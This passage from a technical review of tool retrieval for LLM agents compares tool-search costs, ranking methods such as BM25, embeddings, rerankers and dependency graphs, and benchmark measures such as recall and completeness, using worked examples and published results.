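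Searching the library can lose the caching discount if the harness rewrites the tool list mid-conversation. This changes the start of the prompt, so the provider charges full price for everything after the change. Anthropic's and OpenAI's products avoid this by adding the loaded definitions later in the conversation, but some home-made designs do not.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, show that removing tokens doesn't always save money. They ran Claude Code on paired coding tasks, with and without software that shortens tool output before the model reads it. The most aggressive version removed 38.4% of the tool-output tokens, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Most of the spending was on cached text, where removing a token saves little, and models sometimes made up for missing text by searching again or taking more turns.

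They shortened tool outputs, which accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, but not tool definitions, which together with the system prompt accounted for 74.7%. Tool search could therefore save much more, although the study doesn't report how much of that 74.7% came from the definitions. The warning about extra turns still applies to search.

Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of search directly in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*. They work for Arcade, which sells the search system they tested. Arcade's full catalogue of 8,252 tools takes up about 1.76 million tokens. In the study, agents carried out office tasks across services such as Gmail and Salesforce, either with a fixed list of 100 tools or by searching the same 100.

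With OpenAI's Codex agent, search reduced input tokens by 17.2% and the bill by 5.5%, a saving small enough to be due to chance. With Claude Code, the reductions were 39.6% and 21.8%. But in the Claude Code runs, the search system also kept large tool results out of the conversation, which the fixed list did not, so the whole saving can't be attributed to search. On the 21 tasks that both agents attempted, Claude Code's bill fell by 7.9%. Search did not significantly change how many tasks either agent completed.

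The number of searches affected input use more than the averages suggest. Codex tasks with one search used a median of 28.2% less input than with the fixed list, while those with three searches used 32.3% more. On short lookups in catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, search increased input by 22.0%. How often an agent searches depends partly on how well it describes what it needs. The first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 Codex sessions, and most of the missing tools were ones the agent hadn't asked for.

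### Choosing by size, price and model

A rough calculation gives the point at which searching becomes cheaper. Let D be the number of tokens in the definitions, C the length of the rest of the context, n the number of turns in a task and s the number of searches. If everything comes from the cache, full exposure adds about n × D cached tokens over the task. Searching adds about s × C, because each search is one more turn that rereads the conversation. Leaving out the query and the few definitions it loads, search is cheaper when

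D > (s / n) × C.

For a task of ten turns with one search and 40,000 tokens of conversation, the threshold is 4,000 tokens, or 28 schemas of AppWorld's size. Three searches raise it to 12,000 tokens, or about 85 schemas. Partee and colleagues used a fuller model, with data from their own traffic and the prices of nine language models, and found that a fixed list was cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools, which is between 5,000 and 6,000 tokens at the average size in their catalogue. Anthropic suggests considering search from 10 tools or 10,000 tokens, and the token count is the better guide.

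A developer should show the model the whole library if it takes up less than about 5,000 tokens. Above that, the money at stake depends on the price of tokens. Twenty turns with the AppWorld schemas in the context cost about 47 cents at GPT-5.4's launch prices, with caching after the first turn. The same tokens cost about 4 cents at the prices Partee and colleagues list for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model they used with Codex. With a model that cheap, a developer with a few hundred tools can reasonably ignore the cost and choose whichever design completes more tasks.

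For a strong model, search is usually the better choice once the library passes several hundred tools, since it is about as accurate as showing the whole library and gives faster answers. If nearly every task needs several separate searches, showing the whole library may still be cheaper up to a few hundred tools. For a weak model, showing the whole library is safer as long as the definitions fit comfortably in the context window. GPT-5.1 did better this way even when the library included 1,500 irrelevant tools.

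A library of several thousand tools is too large to show to any model on every turn. A strong model can search it, but a weak one will probably do better with a short list that a developer has picked by hand (the median Arcade gateway starts with 30 tools) or that a retriever has supplied.

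## Indexing and ranking function signatures

A retriever can only return entries from its index, a searchable set that a developer prepares in advance. The text of those entries matters as much as the method for scoring them against a request.

### What an entry contains

Documentation pages are usually too long to serve as entries. Pillow's page on its Image module describes dozens of functions, and a search that returned the whole page would leave the model with most of the work. It is better to give each callable function its own entry, including the module it belongs to, because different libraries reuse the same names. The entry for Pillow's `resize` could look like this:

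```
name:         resize (a method of PIL.Image.Image)
description:  Returns a resized copy of this image.
parameters:   size (required): size in pixels, as (width, height)
              resample, box, reducing_gap (optional)
returns:      Image
example:      im.resize((im.width // 2, im.height))
```

Some services accept alternative arguments for the same job. A weather service might take either a postcode or a latitude and longitude. If the index has a separate entry for each version, the retriever can return the one whose arguments the user has supplied.

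Some parts of an entry are more useful for search than others. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (Tang, Su et al., 2026) ranked tools by one part at a time. Descriptions worked best, followed by examples. Parameters generally did poorly because they carry too little context. For example, a parameter called `size` could belong to hundreds of functions. But parameters sometimes contain an important word that the description lacks. In the entry above, only the parameters and the example mention width.

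The text used for search can also differ from the text the model reads. Tang and colleagues had a language model tidy the documentation for search but recommend giving the original to the model that makes the call, since the tidied version may contain invented details.

### Matching words

BM25, the word-matching method that did badly in the Gorilla and ToolLLM experiments, adds up a score for every word that a request q shares with an entry d:

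BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, d) × (k + 1) / (f(w, d) + k × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

The sum runs over the words w of the request. f(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in the entry, |d| is the entry's length in words, and L is the average length of all entries. The constant k limits how much a repeated word can add, and b sets the penalty for long entries. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Invoke*, use k = 1.5 and b = 0.75 for tools. IDF gives rare words more weight. A common version, for an index of N entries of which n contain the word, is

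IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

This example uses the request "make this picture half as wide" and an index of three entries, each a name and a short description. The right answer is Pillow's `resize`, whose description is the library's own, as quoted in note.nkmk.me's *Resize images with Python, Pillow*. The description of `thumbnail` comes from *Image thumbnail*, a page of an online Pillow course. The last column shows the results if the user types "the" instead of "this".

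| Entry | Words | "make this picture…" | "make the picture…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow `resize`: returns a resized copy of this image | 8 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Pillow `thumbnail`: make an image into a thumbnail, no larger than the given size | 13 | 0.86 | 1.28 |
| NumPy `resize`: return a new array with the specified shape | 9 | 0 | 0.49 |

Pillow's `resize` ranks first for the original request only because both texts contain "this". One entry in three has that word, so its IDF is ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.98. The entry has 8 words and the average is 10, so the rest of the formula gives 2.5 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.85) = 1.10, and the product is 1.08. With "the" in the request, the right function falls from first place to last. Many search programs ignore such common words, which would leave `thumbnail` as the only match, because of the word "make". None of the meaningful words in the request ("picture", "half",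 "wide") appears in any of the three entries. Adding the parameters to the index would bring in "width", but BM25 treats "width" and "wide" as unrelated.

Users who know the right word have a different problem, because functions in different libraries can share a name. For "resize this picture to half its width", matching on the name alone gives Pillow's `resize` a score of 0.52 and NumPy's 0.49. If a program has loaded an 800 by 600 picture as an array and the model calls `np.resize(a, (600, 400, 3))`, NumPy fills the new shape with the old values in order. The result is the top half of the picture, with each row of pixels split into two rows. This mistake is dangerous because no error stops the program, and even a check of the picture's size would pass.

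### Matching meanings

Dense retrieval avoids the need for shared words. An embedding model, a neural network trained on pairs of related texts, turns each entry into a vector (a list of numbers). The developer stores these vectors in the index. The retriever then converts the request in the same way and ranks the entries by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

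sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

A simplified embedding might have only three numbers, measuring how much a text concerns pictures, resizing and data arrays. The request might become (4, 3, 0), both Pillow functions (3, 4, 0) and NumPy's `resize` (0, 3, 4). The request's similarity to each Pillow function is then (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and to NumPy's function 9/25 = 0.36. The misleading name no longer matters much, but Pillow's `resize` and `thumbnail` tie. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and can separate the two, but not by much, because whether a function keeps the proportions is a small part of its description's meaning.

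Training can widen such gaps. A contrastive loss rewards the model for placing a request closer to the right function than to the wrong ones. Liao, Lou and Xiong (2026), in *HyFunc*, use a standard form called InfoNCE:

loss = −ln [ exp(sim(q, f⁺) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, fⱼ) / τ) ]

Here f⁺ is the right function, and the sum covers it and every other function in the same batch of training examples. The temperature τ is a constant that, when small, makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the similarities are 0.7 for `resize`, 0.8 for `thumbnail` and 0.4 for NumPy's function. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.27 and the loss is 1.33. If training swaps the first two similarities, the fraction rises to 0.72 and the loss falls to 0.33. NumPy's function has hardly any effect on either result, so the model learns most from wrong functions with high similarity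 scores, which researchers call hard negatives. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, built a training set of more than 200,000 requests and gave each one ten wrong tools that an existing retriever had ranked highly.

### How document retrievers do on tools

The usual measure of a retriever is recall at k. If a request needs the functions in a set R, and Tₖ is the set of the first k results, then

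recall at k = |R ∩ Tₖ| / |R|,

averaged over all requests. A request that needs two functions, of which one is in the first ten results, has a recall at 10 of 50%. Recall ignores the order within those ten, so researchers also report nDCG@10. A right function at rank r earns 1 / log₂(r + 1), and the measure divides the total by the highest total possible. When only one function is right, first place scores 100 and third place scores 50.

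Shi and colleagues used both measures in ToolRet, a benchmark assembled from more than 30 earlier datasets. After merging duplicates, they had 43,215 tools, including 36,978 web services and 3,794 code functions. They also grouped similar requests and sampled from each group to get 7,615 requests. For each request, GPT-4o wrote an instruction stating what kind of tool would help. For a user who wants a grocery store with good limes, the instruction describes tools that locate grocery stores by place and stock. The table gives the average nDCG@10 over three types of tool.

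| Retriever | Request only | Request and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22.3 | 36.5 |
| ColBERT, trained on web search | 19.5 | 23.8 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 29.0 | 46.0 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 33.8 | 42.7 |

NV-Embed-v1, among the best models for searching documents, had a recall at 10 on ToolRet of only 39% for web services and 40% for code functions when given the request alone. ColBERT, another respected document retriever, did worse than simple word matching. Performance on document search carries over to some extent, since models with higher scores on MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests, also tended to do better on ToolRet (a correlation of 0.79).

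Shi and colleagues blame the low scores partly on vocabulary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word overlap between a request and the right tool's documentation averages 0.06 in ToolRet, compared with 0.27 between queries and documents in MTEB. They also note that most of these models had never trained on tools. The right-hand column of the table overstates how well the models would do in real use, because the instructions describe features of the correct tools, and a real retriever would not get that hint.

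### Reading a request and an entry together

An embedding model processes each entry before any request arrives, so a single vector for `thumbnail` has to serve every request. A reranker processes the request and an entry together, so it can compare "half as wide" directly with a sentence about preserving proportions and lower the score of `thumbnail`. This takes a separate run of the model for every pair, which is too slow for 43,000 tools, so developers apply rerankers only to the best few candidates from a faster method.

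Rerankers can score candidates one at a time (pointwise), compare them in pairs (pairwise) or order a whole list at once (listwise). Pointwise scoring takes little compute but ignores the other candidates, while the compute needed to compare every pair grows quickly with the number of candidates. *MagicSelector* (HONOR's Agentic Search Team, 2026) combines pointwise and listwise training for phone assistants. It trains a reranker first to score single tools and then to order lists, and repeatedly adds wrong tools that the reranker scores highly to the training data as hard negatives.

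An off-the-shelf reranker may not help. Shi and colleagues applied several to the tools that NV-Embed-v1 had retrieved. Given only the request, the best reranker raised nDCG@10 from 33.8 to 35.5, while MonoT5, which was trained on web search, lowered it to 28.9. With the instructions added, the best reranker raised the score from 42.7 to 47.5. Reranking also can't recover a function that the first search missed.

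### Rewriting the descriptions or the request

Because user requests and documentation are worded differently, another approach is to change one or both. Re-Invoke, by Chen and colleagues, changes both and needs no training data. Before any search, a language model reads each tool's documentation and writes ten requests that the tool could answer. The index stores ten copies of the documentation, each with one of these requests attached, and averages their vectors. When a user sends a request, the model extracts what they want and discards the background. In one example, a user planning a trip to France wants to improve their French, and a plain search returns a travel assistant instead of a language tutor.

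On ToolE, a collection of ChatGPT plugins with short descriptions, Re-Invoke raised nDCG@5 (the same measure over five results) from 65.2 to 78.2 for requests that need one tool, and from 53.0 to 72.3 for requests that need several. The invented examples alone raised the single-tool score to 78.1. On ToolBench requests that combine several tools from one category, however, they raised the score only from 38.8 to 41.4, while extracting the user's intentions raised it to 51.6. A team with thin documentation should therefore start by adding invented examples to its descriptions, and a team whose users write long messages should start by extracting intentions from the requests.

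Rewriting a request can also make retrieval worse. Chen and colleagues tested HyDE, in which a language model writes documentation for a hypothetical tool that would suit the request, and the retriever looks for real tools that resemble it. On the same ToolBench requests, the score fell from 38.8 to 22.2, probably because the hypothetical tools had features that no real tool offered. For "make this picture half as wide", a safe rewrite would be "change the width of an image without keeping its proportions", which adds useful words without guessing at the function.

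Past user requests can help retrieval because they contain the words users use, but they exist only for tools that somebody has already used. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (Chakraborty, 2026) added these requests to the index as extra entries and scored each tool by its best-matching entry. In a catalogue of 3,180 tools, the share of requests with a right tool in the first five results rose from 65.8% to 80.1% when examples could exist for the needed tools, but fell from 73.3% to 40.0% when the request needed a tool that nobody had used. For requests needing unused tools, the share also fell from 48.6% to 20.3% on a second catalogue and by less than two points on part of ToolRet.

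When a search ranks each tool by its best-matching entry, every extra entry is another chance to match, so tools without examples rank lower. But the number of entries doesn't explain everything. Chakraborty also gave each tool exactly one example, using a language model to write them for the unused tools, and the success rate for unused tools was still only 47.2%. The real examples may have resembled the test requests in style, since both came from the same source. Re-Invoke avoids the problem, perhaps because the same model writes all its examples, every tool gets ten, and the index averages them.

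Chakraborty's remedy keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. Let a be the similarity between the request and a tool's documentation, and u its similarity to the tool's best example. The method converts each to a z-score, which measures how far a value lies above or below the average for that request, and computes

score = (1 − w) × z(a) + w × z(u)

for tools with examples, and z(a) alone for the others. The weight w comes from a separate set of tools. On the catalogue of 3,180 tools, this found unused tools 5.2 points more often than documentation alone and used tools 14.8 points more often.

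### Using the signature

None of these methods treats a signature as anything more than text. Yet two tools can have nearly the same description and still not be interchangeable, as with the weather service that takes either a postcode or coordinates. Krikorian, Li and Corso (2026), in *NTILC*, train an embedding model to keep such tools apart. They collect each tool's required argument names, argument types, return type and other interface details in a set, Sig, and define the compatibility of two tools as the share of items that their sets have in common:

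compat(t₁, t₂) = |Sig(t₁) ∩ Sig(t₂)| / |Sig(t₁) ∪ Sig(t₂)|

Pillow's `resize` requires `size`, a pair of numbers, and returns an image. Pillow's `thumbnail` requires the same argument but returns nothing. If the sets contain only these argument names, argument types and return types, the two functions share two of four distinct items, so their compatibility is 0.5. NumPy's `resize` requires an array `a` and a tuple `new_shape`, and returns an array. If a pair of numbers and a tuple count as the same type, it shares one of seven distinct items with Pillow's `resize`, so their compatibility is about 0.14.

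The training then adds a penalty for tools whose vectors are too close. For a pair of tools with cosine distance D = 1 − sim and a chosen margin m, the shortfall is ρ = max(0, m − D). The penalty is a weighted average of ρ² over all pairs inside the margin, with each pair weighted by 1 − compat. Training would push NumPy's `resize` away from Pillow's `resize` with a weight of 0.86, and `thumbnail` away from Pillow's `resize` with a weight of 0.5. A second loss, similar in purpose to InfoNCE, pulls requests towards the right tools. In use, NTILC retrieves one tool for each step and restricts the language model to arguments that fit that tool's schema.

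Krikorian and colleagues tested the retriever on requests from five public datasets. The last column covers tools with similar meanings but incompatible signatures.

| Method | Right tool first (%) | Right tool first, confusable tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, not trained on these tools | 82.4 | 66.7 |
| NTILC without the signature penalty | 89.9 | 70.8 |
| NTILC | 91.3 | 75.0 |

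Krikorian and colleagues attribute the last gain, from 70.8% to 75.0%, to the signature penalty. But every figure in that column is a multiple of 1/24, so if the test had 24 cases, the penalty corrected only one. They also report that the share of selections with an incompatible signature fell from 10.1% to 8.7%, but those figures equal the share of all wrong selections, so they add no separate evidence. Ordinary training on the tools did far more, allowing a model with 23 million parameters to beat one with 8 billion.

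The picture example shows a more basic limit of the idea. `thumbnail` is wrong because it keeps the proportions, which its signature doesn't reveal.

Tang and colleagues compare the parts of a signature one by one instead of changing the embedding. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites every tool's documentation into four fields: description, parameters, response and examples.
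2. For each request, BM25 finds 20 descriptions that show the model how this library words things. The model then splits the request into separate needs and writes a matching description, expected response and example for each. It also lists the arguments that the request supplies.
3. A retriever compares each field of the request with the same field of the tool.
4. The final score is a weighted sum of the four similarities, minus a penalty for parameters that nothing in the request seems to fill. The weights come from training on labelled requests.

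Across nine retrievers tested on a mixture of five datasets, nDCG@10 ranged from 32.7 to 42.9 with the raw documentation and from 54.8 to 59.0 with the new method. BM25 scored 58.1 with the new method, higher than most of the embedding models. The choice of retriever matters much less once requests and tools share a format and a vocabulary. However, the method requires a call to a language model for every search.

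Their tests with parts of the method removed show where the gain comes from. These are nDCG@10 scores for a small embedding model, MiniLM, on three of the datasets:

| Version | ToolBench | APIGen | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw documentation and request | 27.9 | 71.3 | 61.1 |
| Both rewritten, but compared as single texts | 28.8 | 59.0 | 66.2 |
| Fields compared separately, with equal weights | 50.7 | 84.7 | 71.4 |
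| Full method without the missing-parameter penalty | 54.0 | 85.2 | 70.7 |
| Full method | 54.1 | 85.2 | 72.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing items of the same kind. The penalty for missing parameters, the part that comes closest to checking whether a call could run, made almost no difference on two datasets and added 1.7 points on the third. So neither this study nor NTILC offers much evidence yet that checking argument compatibility improves a ranking. One reason may be that models can often get a missing argument from an earlier call.

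When Tang and colleagues gave a Qwen3-32B agent the ten top-ranked tools, the new method's better rankings raised the share of tasks the agent completed by 5.5 to 11.9 percentage points, depending on the retriever. But retrievers' scores predicted task completion poorly. On raw documentation, the agent completed 49.3% of tasks with a retriever trained on ToolBench, which scored 49.4, and 54.2% with the general-purpose BGE-Large, which scored 39.8.

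### When several functions are right

One possible reason for that mismatch is that good answers are marked wrong in the benchmarks. ToolRet counts only the tools that the original dataset attached to each request as correct, even though it combines dozens of datasets with overlapping tools. Shi and colleagues knew about this problem but defended their labels, arguing that a retriever should find the most suitable tool, not just a usable one. For example, a search tool with a language setting is better for finding news in Chinese than one without.

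Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*. In their study, five tools in the collection can answer a request for historical events on a given date, but the benchmark marks four of them as wrong. Dataset builders typically generate requests from tools they have already picked, as Qin and colleagues did for ToolLLM, so the label only records which tool the request was generated from, and nobody has compared that tool with the alternatives. This is a strong reply to Shi and colleagues, whose defence assumes that the labelled tool is the best one.

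Zhu and colleagues searched 7,360 requests for valid tools missing from the labels. DeepSeek-V3.2 split each request into single operations. An embedding model retrieved 20 candidates for each operation, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of them could replace the labelled tool. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked whether the resulting combinations would work together, rejecting, for example, those that needed a login from one service to work on another. Of the single operations, 67.9% had at least one alternative, and the average number of accepted combinations per request rose from one to 5.3.

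They then scored each retriever against the accepted combination that best matched its results. The table shows nDCG@10, averaged over the same three tool types as in ToolRet.

| Retriever | One labelled answer | Equivalents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 44.9 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Tool-Embed-4B, trained on tools | 52.0 | 57.1 |

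The eight retrievers without special training on tools gained 6.5 points on average. Tool-Embed-4B's lead over the Qwen3 model of the same size without such training shrank from 7.2 points under the old labels to 3.8 under the new ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the apparent benefit of training came from learning which of several equivalent tools the benchmark labeled correct.

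These corrections don't apply directly to the ToolRet scores given earlier, because Zhu and colleagues used ToolRet's requests with fuller documentation from Tool-DE. *Tools are under-documented* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) created that version by having language models fill in missing details. The judges also read the documentation but never ran the tools, and since the scoring method can only raise a score, every tool they wrongly accepted makes the retrievers look better.

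The choice of candidates may also have favoured some models. Qwen3-Embedding-4B supplied all of them, so the new answers are tools that it tends to rank highly. This model and its larger version gained 8.5 points each, more than any other retriever, while NV-Embed-v1 gained 4.6. This could also partly explain why the advantage of training shrank, because the untrained model in that comparison is Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

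Still, many of the alternatives evidently work. In tests on 568 ToolBench tasks, agents given equivalent tools completed 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points more of the tasks than agents given the labelled ones, in all six task categories. For 14.5% of the requests with a known alternative, Qwen3-Embedding-4B returned an equivalent tool in its first ten results but not the labelled one, and the old scoring counted these searches as failures.

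Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, which is sensible until someone checks the new labels by running the tools. Accepting equivalent functions raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's recall at 10 from 56.7% to 63.3%, but on average more than a third of the functions a request needed were still missing from the first ten results.

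## Retrieving every function a task needs

A missing function does most harm when a request needs several. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the playlist "Road Trip" from a music service. The agent has to make three calls:

```
login(email, password)                -> token
list_playlists(token)                 -> names and ids of the playlists
delete_playlist(token, playlist_id)   -> confirmation
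```

The token is a temporary key that proves the user has logged in. `delete_playlist` requires the token and the playlist's id, which the agent can get only from `login` and `list_playlists`. If the retriever returns `delete_playlist` and `list_playlists` but misses `login`, the agent can't do any of the task, even though the retriever found two thirds of the functions. The retriever is likely to miss `login` because the user doesn't mention logging in.

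Such chains are common in business software. Partee and colleagues found that 504 of the 1,181 tools in the toolkits Arcade built itself need an identifier that only an earlier call can produce.

### Recall and completeness

Recall gives credit for a partly complete set. Completeness at k doesn't. If R is the set of functions a request requires and Tₖ the first k results, then

completeness at k = 1 if Tₖ contains all of R, and 0 otherwise,

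averaged over all requests. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Completeness-Oriented Tool Retrieval for Large Language Models*, made this the goal of their retriever, COLT.

*Tools Are Not Islands* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the two measures diverge. A user flying from Chicago to Tokyo wants flights, a hotel, the weather and a budget converted into yen. Flight terms dominate the request, so a trained retriever scores Flight (0.92), CheapFlight (0.89) and FlightTracker (0.87) highest, followed by Hotel (0.80), Weather (0.55) and Currency (0.32).

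| Results shown | Required tools found | Recall | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Flight, Hotel | 50% | No |
| 5 | Flight, Hotel, Weather | 75% | No |
| 6 | Flight, Hotel, Weather, Currency | 100% | Yes |

If a second request needs one function and the retriever returns it in the first five results, average recall at 5 over the two requests is 87.5% and completeness at 5 is 50%. The gap between the two measures grows with the number of functions a request needs. A retriever that finds each function with 90% probability, independently of the others, finds all six functions of a longer task 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time.

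Retrieval fails for the playlist because the request never mentions a function it depends on, and for the Tokyo trip because near-duplicates of one tool crowd out the other tools.

### Splitting the request and planning ahead

A simple remedy for crowding is to search for each part of the request separately. In the version that Zhang tested, this takes one call to a language model:

1. The model splits the request into short sub-requests, including steps the user left out, such as looking up an item before acting on it.
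2. The retriever ranks the library against each sub-request.
3. The program takes the first result from every list, then the second from every list, and so on, skipping duplicates.

For the Tokyo trip, the first four results would probably cover flights, hotels, weather and currency. The playlist request is harder because the model has to predict that this service requires a login.

The model can also imagine the functions it needs before it sees any. Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Plan or Retrieve First?*, a study from Apple, compared this with searching for the request directly. In their planning method, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes two or three stubs, each an invented function name with a reason for needing it. The retriever scores every real function t by its best match with any stub s:

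score(t) = max over s of sim(s, t).

The library was a 46,984-function version of ToolBench, the RapidAPI collection from ToolLLM. The table shows recall at 5 for the whole library and for a sample of about 1,000 functions.

| Requests | Functions in library | Direct search (%) | Planning first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 1,000 | 64.6 | 58.6 |
| One tool | 46,984 | 37.5 | 29.7 |
| Several tools in one category | 1,000 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
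| Several tools in one category | 46,984 | 14.3 | 18.5 |

At every library size tested, direct search did better when a request needed one tool, and planning did better when it needed several. The same was true with the open model gpt-oss-120b. For requests that spanned categories, the two methods had similar recall, and the better method differed between the two models.

Direct search works better when a request contains the tool's own words. For example, "Latest news about crime in Germany" retrieves German Police and Crime News Live, while the stub `news_article_search_api` omits "crime" and "Germany". Planning helps when the user describes a need in terms the documentation doesn't use.

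Part of planning's advantage comes from searching more widely, because each stub retrieves its own candidates. On requests for several tools in one category, direct search had a recall of 18.6% with ten results, about the same as planning with five (18.4%). Direct search with 20 results reached 22.9%, compared with 23.4% for planning with ten. A developer can therefore get much the same recall by showing twice as many functions, without waiting for an extra model call. Zhang and colleagues object that this halves the share of useful results.

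They measured recall rather than completeness. Five results could not have included every function that many of these requests needed, because a "tool" in ToolBench is a web service with several functions, and even the single-tool requests needed 5.2 functions on average.

*Beyond Single-Shot* (Fang and Glass, 2026) introduces ToolQP, in which a small planner model with 1.7 billion parameters splits the request into sub-tasks, writes a search for each, reads the results and searches again if necessary. ToolQP then ranks each function by its best position in any of the searches. Fang and Glass trained the planner on 10,000 example searches generated by GPT-4.1-mini, including some failed attempts followed by better ones, and then used reinforcement learning to reward searches that found the right functions.

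ToolQP raised completeness at 10 from 27.0% to 35.8% on the parts of ToolRet least like its training data, while the best reranker reached 29.7%. A 30-billion-parameter model that followed the same procedure without ToolQP's training reached 33.0%, so the procedure accounts for much of the gain.

One of their examples has the same hidden step as the playlist example. The request "Modify password" needs `ModifyPassword` and `GetUserToken`, which supplies a token that `ModifyPassword` requires. The top five results of a plain search included `ForgotPassword` and `OpenBankAccount` but not `GetUserToken`. ToolQP found `GetUserToken` by searching for a function that also handled user authentication.

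MCP-Zero, which Fei, Zheng and Feng proposed in 2025, searches in two steps. For each function it needs, the model names a kind of server and an operation. The matcher first finds the five servers closest to the kind named, then returns the three tools on them that best fit the request. A poor server match can rule out the right tool before the matcher compares it with the request.

### Letting a model navigate a hierarchy

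Many catalogues already have categories, and a model can browse them as a person would. Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, built such a system on the 16,000 RapidAPI functions, using GPT-4 at every level:

1. A top-level agent reads the request and creates an agent for each promising category, such as sports or finance.
2. Each category agent looks through its services and passes small groups of them to further agents.
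3. Those agents read the functions of their services and add useful ones to a shared pool.
4. The search stops when one of them checks the pool and judges that it can solve the request, or when the pool is full, at 64 functions in the main version.
5. A solver tries to complete the task. If it fails, the agents resume with the reason for the failure, starting at the lowest level.

AnyTool solved 58.2% of the ToolBench requests that Du and colleagues had checked by hand. GPT-4 solved 31.8% of them with ToolLLM's retriever and 38.9% when given the benchmark's reference functions.

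On one group of multi-tool requests, AnyTool succeeded 58.9% of the time, compared with 38.3% for GPT-4 with the reference functions. However, AnyTool was the only system that could try again after a failure. Its success rate fell to 19.6% without retries and to 22.4% without the hierarchy, both below GPT-4's rate.

Du and colleagues also found a fault in ToolLLM's scoring, which counted a request as passed if the judge decided that the retrieved functions couldn't solve it. A retriever could therefore raise the score by returning nothing useful, and randomly chosen functions earned a pass rate of 99.0%. With the fault removed, ToolLLaMA solved 22.9% of the checked requests with retrieved functions and 25.6% with the reference functions. This reverses the small advantage for retrieval that Qin and colleagues had reported, although the two sets of requests differ.

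### Learning which functions belong together

A dependency graph records which functions supply inputs to others. Graph-of-Skills, which Liu, Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, builds its graph before any request arrives. It links two functions when the output schema of one matches an input of the other, and a language model can propose further links. It then ranks with personalised PageRank, a method that starts from the functions resembling the request and spreads their scores along the links:

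r = (1 − a) × s + a × W r

Here s holds the starting scores, W divides each function's score equally among the functions it links to, and a sets how much of the score passes along those links.

In a simplified version of the playlist example, the search matches only `delete_playlist`, and each function links to those that supply its inputs. `delete_playlist` links to `list_playlists` and `login`, and `list_playlists` links to `login`. With a = 0.5, `delete_playlist` scores 0.50, `login` 0.19 and `list_playlists` 0.13. `login` now ranks second, though it shares no words with the request. The method depends on functions declaring what they return, which many tools don't do.

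COLT learns such connections from past requests. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, an embedding model learns to place requests close to the functions they need. The second adds graphs that link requests, functions and scenes, which are groups of functions that serve a task together. A graph neural network updates each function's vector using those of its neighbours, so functions that often work together influence one another's vectors. In use, COLT ranks functions by their individual similarity to the request, without calling a language model. According to Qu and colleagues, an embedding model with 11 million parameters trained this way outperformed one with 340 million.

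Later studies disagree about the value of COLT's second stage, which uses graphs. *MassTool* (2025) found that COLT was the best of the existing methods it tested, and attributes its performance to the graphs. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), however, the first stage alone did far better than the version with graphs.

HYSET, the method of Hong and colleagues, scores whole sets. For a request q and a candidate set E of m functions,

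score(q, E) = Σ zₐᵀ Mₘ z_b + fit(q, E).

The sum runs over every pair of functions in the set, and zₐ and z_b are the vectors of the two functions in each pair. The matrix Mₘ determines how well two functions go together in a set of that size. Set size matters. For example, weather and currency tools appear together in 0.4% of ToolBench's two-tool sets but 23% of its four-tool sets. The second term measures how well the set suits the request. HYSET can't score every set from thousands of functions, so it first picks 20 candidates and then scores all 21,699 sets of up to five of them.

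After training on ToolBench's roughly 200,000 labelled requests, HYSET with a BERT embedding model scored 77.6% on completeness at 5. ToolGen, which gives each tool its own token, scored 70.0%, and COLT scored 69.0%.

### Six structures on the same requests

These methods were tested on different data, which made them hard to compare. Zhang's October 2026 study ran one or two examples of each structure on the same requests, starting with the 7,961 in the released version of ToolRet. The table gives completeness at 10, in percent, by the number of functions a request needs. Each search covered only the request's own source dataset, which is easier than searching all of ToolRet.

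| Retriever | One | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base, a general embedding model | 67.2 | 42.6 | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| e5-base, another one | 63.5 | 40.5 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| COLT, first stage only | 64.2 | 52.5 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Splitting the request, with bge-base | 66.4 | 45.0 | 23.3 | 16.9 |
| Graph-of-Skills, schema links only | 58.3 | 25.5 | 9.2 | 7.9 |

A developer who compared methods only on single-function requests would choose bge-base, but it falls behind both COLT and splitting when a request needs two or three functions. This is hard to see in the overall average because 55% of ToolRet's requests need only one function. COLT was trained on ToolBench, which is part of ToolRet, but it still beat bge-base on multi-function requests when Zhang removed ToolBench from ToolRet.

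The main tests used 345 AppWorld requests with a library of 456 functions, and 103 MCP-Bench tasks with a library of 257 tools. Each AppWorld request needs 2 to 12 functions, with a median of 6. Zhang used expert labels of which function supplies which input for the AppWorld requests. MCP-Bench has no such labels, so Zhang treated the tools named in each task's detailed description as the required set. These are reference answers, and other sets might also complete the tasks.

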